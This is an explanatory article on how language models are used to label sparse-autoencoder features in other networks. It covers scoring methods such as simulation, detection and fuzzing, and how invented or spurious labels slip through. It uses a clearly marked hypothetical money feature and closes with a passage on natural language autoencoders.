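# Invented explanations and spurious correlations in automated feature labelling

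## How features are labelled and the ways a label can be wrong

Automated feature labelling uses one language model to write short descriptions of the units inside another neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal parts. A modern language model has too many units for anyone to read through, so researchers search the descriptions instead, publish them in online catalogues, and rely on them when choosing which part of a model to monitor or edit. The language model that writes a description has usually seen only a few dozen snippets of text for that unit. Some descriptions are wrong, and a test that catches one kind of mistake can completely miss another.

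### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one fixed position in a layer's list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run a large body of text through the model and look at the tokens where its activation is high.

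A single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted mix of neurons. These mixes overlap, but only a few concepts are present at any one token, so the network can still distinguish them.

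A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to recover those directions. It takes the list of activations at one token, a vector $x$ of length $d$, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each item is present:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from those strengths:

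$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the activity of one feature, and the column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction which that feature contributes. (Researchers also use "feature" more loosely for any unit whose activity they want to explain, neurons included.) Training minimises

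$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that most features are at zero on any given token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs with this loss. They also held every direction to the same length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and stretching the directions to compensate. Some later designs drop the second term and simply keep a fixed number of features per token.

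In their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than recovery of any particular structure. Nothing in the objective favours features that a person could put into words, and each feature comes out of training as a numbered column without a name.

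*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size of an SAE. At five minutes per feature, one person working full time would need about eight months to label an SAE at the small end of that range and about eleven years for one at the large end. Those times are for a single layer. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers, so a dictionary of 131,000 features on each would give about 5.5 million features in total. According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand typically cover around a hundred.

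### The labelling pipeline

Using a language model to label features goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 and then grade the descriptions. OpenAI's announcement of the same title gives the number of neurons as 307,200. Later tools follow the same basic procedure. A common open one is Delphi, a library that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) released and documented in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

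**Collecting examples.** Delphi runs the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and records where each feature is active and how strongly. Text on which a feature is active is called an activating example, and the top examples are those with the strongest activity. The choice of corpus limits what a label can describe. If a feature responds to Fortran code and the sample contains none, there will be no activating examples to base a label on.

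**Prompting the explainer.** The explainer is the language model that writes the label. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), researchers using the original method ran 50,000 texts through the model being studied and showed the explainer the 20 with the strongest activations. Delphi shows 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. Its prompt tells the explainer to describe briefly what the excerpts have in common, not to list possible interpretations, and to give the finished description on the last line. The explainer therefore has to return one label even if the excerpts share several patterns or none.

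The choice of examples given to the explainer affects the label a good deal. Paulo and colleagues show a feature for which the top examples led the explainer to describe buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples drawn from the feature's whole range of activity also brought in "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For a second feature, the top examples were plainly about food, but the wider sample, which included many weak activations, produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles.

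**Prompting the scorer.** The scorer is the language model that tests the label, and it can be the same model as the explainer in a fresh session. It receives the label and new excerpts, and must predict from the label alone where the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues stress that their scorer was never given a true activation of the feature.

**Computing a score.** A program compares the scorer's answers with the recorded activity and expresses the result as a number. Three versions of this number are common in the literature.

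### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Simulation* is the original score. The scorer predicts a strength $s_t$ for every token $t$ in the test excerpts, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activity $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means no linear relation. A typical feature is inactive on almost every token, so random excerpts would contain hardly any activity to predict. Researchers therefore often score labels on a "top-and-random" mix of the strongest examples and randomly chosen text. Bricken and colleagues preferred to sample across the full range of activation strengths, and correlated ranks instead of raw values.

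Simulation is expensive, because the scorer has to commit itself at every token. Paulo and colleagues also argue that it answers a harder question than it needs to. For a unit that is nearly always at zero, most of the variation lies in whether it is active at all, so a label ought to work as a yes-or-no classifier. Their *detection* score follows from that. The scorer reads whole excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and decides for each one whether it fits the label. With $P$ activating excerpts, of which the scorer accepts $TP$, and $N$ non-activating ones, of which it rejects $TN$, the score is the balanced accuracy:

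$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balancing matters when a test has unequal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts. In an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, tested each label on 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the activity range, and 20 random non-activating ones. A scorer that marked every excerpt as activating would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each, which makes balanced and ordinary accuracy the same. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with an open 70-billion-parameter model costs about $590 for detection and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

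*Fuzzing* applies the same formula to single tokens. In EleutherAI's version, every test excerpt activates the feature and has marks around some of its tokens. In five out of seven excerpts, the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. In the other two, they are on randomly chosen tokens where it is inactive. The scorer uses the label to judge whether the marking is correct. $P$ is now the number of correctly marked excerpts, and $N$ is the number of wrongly marked ones.

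A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection if it identifies the right kind of word but includes little about the surrounding text. The reverse can happen if it identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word.

### A made-up feature and its wrong labels

Suppose a hypothetical feature is active on amounts of money, such as "$12", "fifty euros", "three hundred rupees" or the total on a receipt. It is most strongly active on large sums written in the abbreviated style of British newspapers, such as "£40m", so its top examples all come from British newspapers, and nearly all from reports about ministers and public spending. An explainer given only these top examples could mislabel the feature in several ways.

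The explainer might produce the label "transfer fees for footballers". Large sums and British newspapers do suggest football, but none of the excerpts mentions it. This is an *invented label*, a hallucination in the strict sense, because it names a pattern that the explainer's examples do not contain. Anyone can catch the error by checking the label against those examples.

"British politics" is a worse label, because rereading the examples only seems to confirm it. Ministers and departments appear in nearly every excerpt, but they have nothing to do with when the feature is active. The feature stays at zero on a speech about voting reform and is active on an American grocery bill. A *spurious label* names a pattern that is present in the examples but does not determine the feature's activity. To expose one, a tester needs text that contains the named pattern without the pattern that activates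 the feature, or the reverse.

The explainer could also identify the right subject but make the label too broad or too narrow. "Numbers" is too broad because it covers every text that activates the feature but also dates, football scores and telephone numbers, which do not. "Sums in pounds sterling" is too narrow because everything it covers activates the feature, but so do sums in dollars, euros and rupees. The standard measures of these faults are precision, the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall, the share of activating texts that fit the label. "Numbers" has high recall and low precision, while "sums in pounds sterling" has high precision and low recall. For a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", EleutherAI gives "the word *stop*" as a label that is too broad and "*stop* after *don't*" as one that is too narrow.

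A spurious label differs from both because it covers some texts that don't activate the feature and misses some that do. "British politics" covers speeches that don't activate the feature and misses most of the mentions of money that do, so its precision and recall are both poor. On the top examples, though, it looks nearly perfect. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how people evaluate feature labels, notes that checking a label against the top examples measures only recall, and ignores both the weaker activations and every text that fits the label without activating the feature.

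The detection formula shows how much this matters. The counts below, like the feature, are made up. They give the number of excerpts, out of 100 in each group, that a competent scorer might accept under each label.

| Label | Activating, all strengths | Activating, strongest only | Random non-activating | Score, all strengths | Score, strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money (correct) | 96 | 100 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
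| Numbers (too broad) | 98 | 100 | 44 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sums in pounds sterling (too narrow) | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| British politics (spurious) | 22 | 96 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Transfer fees for footballers (invented) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

If the tester draws activating excerpts only from the strongest activations, the narrow label outscores the correct one and the spurious label nearly matches it. Sampling across all strengths separates the labels' scores, entirely because of differences in recall. The random non-activating excerpts provide almost no evidence against "British politics", because few random web texts are about British politics. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a randomly chosen text is unlikely to resemble anything that activates the feature. A stricter test uses hard negatives,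 which are texts that fit the label or resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. The speech on voting reform would be a hard negative for "British politics".

Fuzzing gives different results for the same labels. Given an excerpt in which a chancellor sets aside £40m for buses, a scorer using the label "British politics" will tend to approve marks around "chancellor" and reject marks around "£40m", although the feature fires on "£40m". This spurious label therefore fails even on the strongest examples. "Numbers" passes easily, because "£40m" is a number and the randomly marked words mostly are not.

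### Labels that describe the wrong end of the feature

These labels are all meant to describe when a feature is active, but they may leave out how it affects the model's output. Suppose the money feature's main effect is to make "million" and "billion" more likely as the next word. The label "amounts of money" would still predict where the feature is active and would still score 0.97. But a developer who turned the feature up, hoping to get more text about prices, might get a model that writes "million" after any number, including counts of people or stars.

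OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its announcement. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, might signal that a capital letter is likely to come next, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the activating text looks the same in both cases. EleutherAI found a real feature that activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation and made the tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. An accurate description of such a feature's input would have to reproduce much of the computation that leads the model to predict a feminine pronoun, while its output can be described in three words.

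*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) treats describing what activates a feature and describing what the feature does to the output as two tasks, each with its own evaluation. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the first kind of description, so passing all three does not show whether a label is right about the feature's effect on the output.

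*FADE* (2025) grades labels on four measures, partly to cover this gap: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reuses them and gives working definitions. For clarity, a language model writes new text to fit the label, and the tester checks whether this text activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness measures how the feature reacts to text that expresses the described concept. Purity measures how well the label separates activating from non-activating text. For faithfulness, the tester alters the feature, lets the model write, and has a judge rate how well the output matches the label. "Sums in pounds sterling" should do well on clarity, since any text written to fit it contains money. "British politics" should do badly on clarity, and "amounts of money" could fail on faithfulness alone.

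### When the fault lies in the feature

Many units may lack the clean meaning that the money feature has had so far. If that feature were also active on Korean verbs and semicolons, "amounts of money" would be too narrow, but even a better explainer could not find a short label that was right. OpenAI also raises the possibility that a unit tracks a single concept for which people have no word.

Kim and colleagues use this distinction to categorise failures. They attribute a failure to the explainer when the examples share a pattern that the label omits. The pattern may be on the surface, such as a common word ending, or in the context, such as a topic or tone. They attribute a failure to the SAE when a feature is active on a mixture with no coherent pattern, or when two features split one concept arbitrarily. For example, two money features might each be active on an arbitrary half of all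 prices. The label "amounts of money" would fit the examples of both, but it wouldn't show that each feature misses half the cases. Feature absorption is a related defect that leaves arbitrary gaps in what a feature covers. A money feature might respond to every currency except the yen because a more specialised feature is active there instead.

A low score can result from an explainer's error or a defective feature, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. An explainer's error can be fixed with a new label, but a defective feature requires retraining the SAE or leaving the feature out of any analysis that depends on its meaning.

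Inspecting a feature by hand can also fail to show what it responds to. Bricken and colleagues found three features that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious rule and could easily have been mistaken for noise, but they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. To find this rule from the same strings, an explainer would have needed to decode them, or at least identify decoding as worth trying.

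Because there is no correct label to check against, Kim and colleagues have several explainers label the same feature independently and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They also check other scores, because explainers may share biases. This caution seems right, since three explainers given the same British newspaper excerpts could well agree on "British politics" even if that label is wrong.

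## Why a plausible but false label is easy to find

"British politics" is the wrong label for the money feature, but it fits nearly every excerpt the explainer received. A few dozen excerpts will usually fit several descriptions, and common ways of choosing excerpts and scoring labels make it easier for a false one to pass.

### Many descriptions and few examples

Suppose that an explainer can choose among $m$ descriptions, none of which has anything to do with the feature, and that each fits a random text with probability $p$. A given description then fits all $k$ examples with probability $p^k$. If the descriptions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them fits every example is

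$$1-(1-p^k)^m$$

With 1,000 descriptions the results are as follows.

| Share of texts each description fits | Examples | Average number of descriptions that fit all | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 11.5 | nearly 1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Twenty examples are plenty if each description fits half of all texts, but far too few if each fits 80%, which is realistic when the examples all come from one domain. "Mentions a public body", "concerns plans for the future" and "written in a formal style" might each fit four out of five newspaper reports on public spending. To keep the chance of a false fit below 5%, the explainer would need 15 examples at $p = 0.5$ and 45 at $p = 0.8$.

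A thousand descriptions is also a modest number. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains the general rule that if specifying a hypothesis takes too many bits, some hypotheses will fit the sample by chance. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible labels, which takes one more example to offset when $p = 0.5$. Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 come to about 100 bits, so ruling out every possible ten-word label would take more than 100 examples. That estimate is pessimistic because most ten-word strings are nonsense that no explainer would write, but longer labels do need more evidence.

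The formula assumes independence, which hides two things. One is that descriptions overlap. "Ministers", "government departments" and "public spending" tend to fit the same excerpts, so false fits arrive in clusters and the chance of getting at least one is lower than the formula gives. (The average number of fits stays at $mp^k$ however much they overlap.)

The examples used to label a feature aren't independent, so a false label can fit all of them by coincidence. If "British politics" fits 2% of random web texts, the chance that it fits 20 independent ones is about $10^{-34}$. But if the excerpts all come from the same few newspapers, the other 19 are very likely to fit once the first one does. These 20 excerpts then give little more evidence than one about whether the topic matters to the feature, and another hundred from the same newspapers would add little.

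*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates these two problems. The position paper is named after a brain scan that seemed to show a dead fish responding to photographs. Estimation error includes chance findings from testing many hypotheses, and standard statistical corrections address it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. The paper argues that, in that case, a spurious explanation becomes more likely to be found as the set of hypotheses grows larger and more complex. One remedy it proposes is to restrict which explanations are allowed.

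*Semantic Regexes* shows that restricting the language of labels need not make them much less accurate. Its explainer has to write labels in a small formal language of exact strings, word families, topics and contexts. These labels scored about as well as those from one of the usual free-text methods, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139. The study didn't measure whether fewer of them were spurious.

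### Rare features

Most features are active on a tiny share of texts, but detection tests often use as many activating excerpts as non-activating ones. This makes a label look much more precise than it would be on ordinary text. For a label with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and a feature that is active on a share $\pi$ of texts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$. In a test with 1,000 activating texts and 1,000 others, the scorer accepts 900 of the activating texts and 20 of the others, so precision is 0.98. If the feature is active on one in 1,000 ordinary texts, then in a million of them the scorer, using the same label, accepts 900 of the 1,000 activating texts and 19,980 of the other 999,000, so precision is about 0.04. Balanced accuracy is 0.94 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common the feature is.

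To reach a precision of even 0.5 on ordinary text, this label would need a false-positive rate below one in 1,100. A test with 100 non-activating excerpts can't establish a rate that low. A label with a false-positive rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no false positives in such a test, though its precision on ordinary text would be about 0.08. Low precision on ordinary text isn't proof of a bad label, however, because the scorer also makes mistakes. In the made-up table for the money feature, it wrongly accepted two of 100 random excerpts under the correct label.

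Paulo and Belrose (2025), two of Delphi's developers, ran into this problem when they tried to replace part of a small language model with labels of its features. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, they trained a transcoder on the model. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but reproduces a layer's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 features, of which exactly 32 were active at any token. They then had a second language model predict each feature's activity from its label. They point out that even if the predictor correctly rejected 99% of the inactive features, it would mark about 320 as active, ten times the true number. It actually rejected about 80%, or more than 6,000 false activations per token.

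They corrected for this by rescaling the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false activations but also some correct ones, and the resulting model was hardly better than one with the layer's output set to zero. The predictor was a fairly weak model with 8 billion parameters, so some of the errors may come from the predictor rather than the labels. Labels with higher detection scores had fewer false positives, so the score carries some information, but it doesn't guarantee anything like the specificity that rare features require.

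Other ways of computing the score also have weaknesses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as plain accuracy instead of balanced accuracy. On ordinary text, a label that fits nothing would be 99.9% accurate for a feature that is active in one of every 1,000 texts. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1, which combines precision and recall, and adds a version adjusted for frequency because some features are active many orders of magnitude more often than others. For the label in the example, F1 is 0.94 on the balanced test and 0.08 on ordinary text.

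*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested a range of metrics by adding wrong entries to a concept's labels, or deleting correct ones, and counting how often the score fell as it should. In two settings with an image network trained to recognise places, recall never fell when the researchers added wrong entries, and plain accuracy never fell when they deleted correct ones. When they added wrong entries, balanced accuracy fell 99% of the time in the final layer but only 66% of the time in an earlier one. Correlation over all the data nearly always fell, while correlation over a mix of top-activating and random inputs, a common choice for simulation scores, fell about half the time.

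A broad label can also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of "plural nouns", which labels 101 features in an existing annotation set. If each of those features were active on a separate portion of the plural nouns, the label's precision would average below 1% across them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say that generated labels tend to be too broad, and find that hard negatives are better at proving them wrong.

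### The strongest examples are a biased sample

Explainers are very often given only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so the examples can all come from a single domain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls it standard to use the ten highest-activating sequences, and the methods compared in *Semantic Regexes* use the top five, ten or twenty.

Suppose the money feature is active on 10,000 excerpts, a tenth of them from British political reporting. Suppose also that its strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 6 in the political excerpts and 4 in the others. A random sample of 20 activating excerpts would contain about two political ones. But about 23 political excerpts and an average of 0.3 others would have a strength above 8, so the top 20 would be almost entirely political. With only 1,000 activating excerpts to choose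 from, about 18 of the top 20 would be political. Running the model over more text therefore makes the top 20 less representative, because they come from further out in the tail.

*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) acknowledges that extreme activations may not be typical. It therefore uses the top ten examples instead of the single strongest, but no more than ten because weaker examples add noise. This gives some protection against one unusual excerpt, but none if the strongest activations all come from one kind of music. In image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* found that methods which look only at highly activating inputs tend to produce labels that are too specific and don't describe the weaker activations. Only one of the five methods it tested with human raters was designed to explain the full range of activations.

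Sampling across the whole range still can't reveal anything that the corpus lacks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It almost perfectly separated English sentences containing the phrase from those without it, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The label should have included "in English", but a corpus almost entirely in English would give an explainer no reason to add it.

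The same study found a feature that distinguished Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The study counts this label as incorrect and doesn't trace where it came from. The feature's strongest examples may have been lists of authors with Italian surnames, which would make the label spurious in much the same way as "British politics".

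### Picking the winner

Some false labels get through because a researcher generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is an estimate with some random error, and the winner is likely to be a label whose error happened to be favourable. If $n$ labels have the same true score $q$ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the winner is

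$$q + c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.16 for five labels and 1.54 for ten. Take ten equally mediocre labels for the money feature, under each of which the scorer is right on 75% of activating and 75% of non-activating excerpts. With 100 excerpts of each kind, $\sigma$ is about 0.03, so the winner should score about 0.80 instead of 0.75. With 50 activating and 20 non-activating excerpts, as in EleutherAI's early version, $\sigma$ is almost 0.06 and the winner should score about 0.84.

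Researchers usually score all the candidate labels on the same excerpts, so the errors in the scores are partly correlated and the winner's score is less inflated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the inflation by about 30%. Scoring the winner again on excerpts that weren't used to choose it removes the inflation on average.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021), which deals with choosing the best description of part of a dataset, describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses tested. Without it, testing ten independent labels that all do no better than chance would give a 40% probability of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The same kind of mistake had serious consequences in neuroscience, where analyses that weren't independent produced spuriously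 large correlations between brain and behaviour, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions. Nobody seems to have measured how much selection inflates scores in real labelling pipelines. The number of features creates a similar problem, since someone who searches thousands of them for a link to one topic will find some by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies false discovery control to that search.

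### What the explainer expects to find

When two labels fit the examples equally well, something other than the examples has to decide between them. Bayes' rule makes this explicit for labels $A$ and $B$ and examples $E$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both labels make the examples equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the prior odds alone determine which label is more probable. Suppose a feature is active on the letter "m" directly after a digit. In British newspapers, its strongest examples might all be sums such as "£40m", just like those of the money feature. An explainer would almost certainly choose the label "large sums of money", which is false because the feature also activates on "the 40m sprint".

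Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested such preferences directly. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen texts sorted into two groups so that two rules explained the sorting equally well. In one case, the first group contained positive film reviews and the second negative restaurant reviews, so the rule could be sentiment or subject. They then asked the models to sort texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions generally sorted by sentiment rather than by length, punctuation, capital letters or the presence of a particular word.

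On tasks with pairs of texts, the plain version tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning. This matters for labelling because explainers are normally models trained to follow instructions. The tendency was also hard to change. Averaged over all the tasks, the instruction-trained version followed the alternative rule on 30.5% of the test texts. When some of the sixteen examples fitted only the alternative rule, the figure rose to just 51.6%. Telling the model in words which rule to use raised it to 54.7%.

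These models are old and sorted texts rather than writing labels, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current explainers. But individual labels show the same tendency. *Semantic Regexes* gives the example of a feature that responds to the string "54". A free-text explainer mentioned the string but unnecessarily added that it indicated "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events".

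The excerpts shown to an explainer may not contain the information needed to label a positional feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) looked at the most frequently active features in several SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. One became stronger towards the end of the context and was active on about 40% of tokens. A second was strongest near the beginning, and a third had its highest values at the first token. An explainer that sees short excerpts cut from longer texts can't tell where each one came from, so whatever topic it names will be wrong. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that the features active unusually often include some that track position, individual letters and parts of speech, and notes that they are hard to interpret from their activation patterns alone. There is also a theoretical argument that training for sparsity favours simple cues,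 which would make mismatches with what an explainer tends to propose more common.

Letting the explainer write its own test sentences would help only if those sentences could prove its label wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language-model set-ups on a classic psychological task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more triples to work out the rule, and is told whether each one fits. Most set-ups mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, when reasoning at length, made about seven such proposals for every one that contradicted its guess. Among the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

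A confirming test, which uses an example that fits the proposed label, can expose a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. If the explainer labels the money feature "sums in pounds sterling", testing more sums in pounds will never reveal the mistake, but testing euros will. If the label is "numbers", testing a date will show that it is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this point, and their hidden rules were generally broad, the kind for which confirming tests are least useful.

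### Correlations inside the feature

In the cases so far, the feature represented one concept and only the label was wrong. An SAE can also learn a feature that mixes two concepts because they tend to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial data whose true concepts were known. The crucial setting is L0, the average number of SAE features active at once.

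Their smallest experiment had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept, $A$, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five perfectly. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each gained a component of $A$. When $A$ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative.

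A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that concept $B$ is present and the SAE has no room to activate a separate feature for $A$. Let $q$ be the probability that $A$ is present given $B$, and let the decoder's constant term already supply $A$'s overall average, $\mu$. If the feature for $B$ adds an amount $c$ of $A$'s direction, the expected squared error in that direction is

$$q(1-q) + (q - \mu - c)^2$$

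The error is smallest at $c = q - \mu$, so a clean feature ($c = 0$) minimizes it only when the two concepts are uncorrelated. With $\mu = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$, adding 0.2 of $A$ reduces the error from 0.28 to 0.24. If $A$ is politics and $B$ is amounts of money, the money feature gains a small politics component because this improves the reconstruction.

The effect was large in a second experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the correct concepts and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction quality would have meant rejecting the correct one. Every feature in the trained SAE was affected. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features were still correct.

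Real language models are harder to judge, because nobody knows how many concepts are present at a token, and the toy data assume that every concept is a separate direction at right angles to the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of settings. Overlap between the features' directions rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and performance at picking out known concepts peaked near the same point. They consider this overlap more useful for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding the exact optimum. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. If those values are too low, the label "British politics" could be partly right for a money feature in such an SAE, and the label "amounts of money" would then be incomplete.

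## Tests in which the right answer is known

The money feature's labels were easy to sort into right and wrong because the feature was made up. Nobody wrote the rule for a real feature, so researchers can test a label such as "British politics" but can't look up the right answer. To count invented explanations directly, they need cases where they already know the answer. They can write a rule themselves and hide it from the explainer, or have a model describe something the researchers can read, such as the text another model was processing.

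### Hidden rules and random texts

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark in which explainers describe functions whose rules are hidden from them. The functions take numbers or text and imitate parts of trained networks. Some include noise or follow a different rule over part of their input range. One explainer was an agent that chose its own inputs and revised its hypothesis as results came in. Its descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details.

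Even an explainer that reasons perfectly can miss an exception. If the exception covers a share $e$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random inputs all avoid it is $(1-e)^n$. If it covers 5%, 20 random inputs all miss it 36% of the time, and the explainer would need 59 to bring that below 5%. The usual scores may not reveal the omission either. If the money feature ignored sums in yen, "amounts of money" would still score about 0.97 for detection, because few of the test excerpts would mention yen.

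A tester could measure invention on its own by giving the explainer material with no rule behind it. The tester would draw 40 random excerpts, mark random tokens in each, and present them in the usual format with made-up activation strengths. Any label that named a rule would be invented or spurious. The prompt would have to allow the answer "no pattern", which Delphi's normal prompt does not.

Random web texts have little in common, so a test that uses them would mainly reveal invented explanations. Spurious labels such as "British politics" would be more likely if all the excerpts came from the same few newspapers.

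An explainer that always answered "no pattern" would pass a test made only of random excerpts, so the tester should also include excerpts that follow a rule and report both error rates. If one feature in five has no pattern, and an explainer labels 60% of those features and 90% of the rest, about 14% of its labels will describe patterns that don't exist. Even if an explainer gave no labels to 100 random sets, the true rate at which it labels such sets could still be as high as 3%.

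### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

A verbaliser is a language model trained to read another model's activations directly and describe them in words. It usually describes everything present at one token rather than a single feature. Researchers can check many of its statements against the text that the other model was processing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which consist of two language models, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$, which should be as close to $h$ as possible. Fraser-Taliente,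 Kantamneni and colleagues trained verbalisers for three of Anthropic's Claude models and released others for open models.

Untrained copies of the target write nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be attending to there. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.

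Reinforcement learning followed. The verbaliser wrote descriptions of new activations, and training made those with a low reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions, and a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from its starting point. The researchers measured progress as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

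Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Supervised training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

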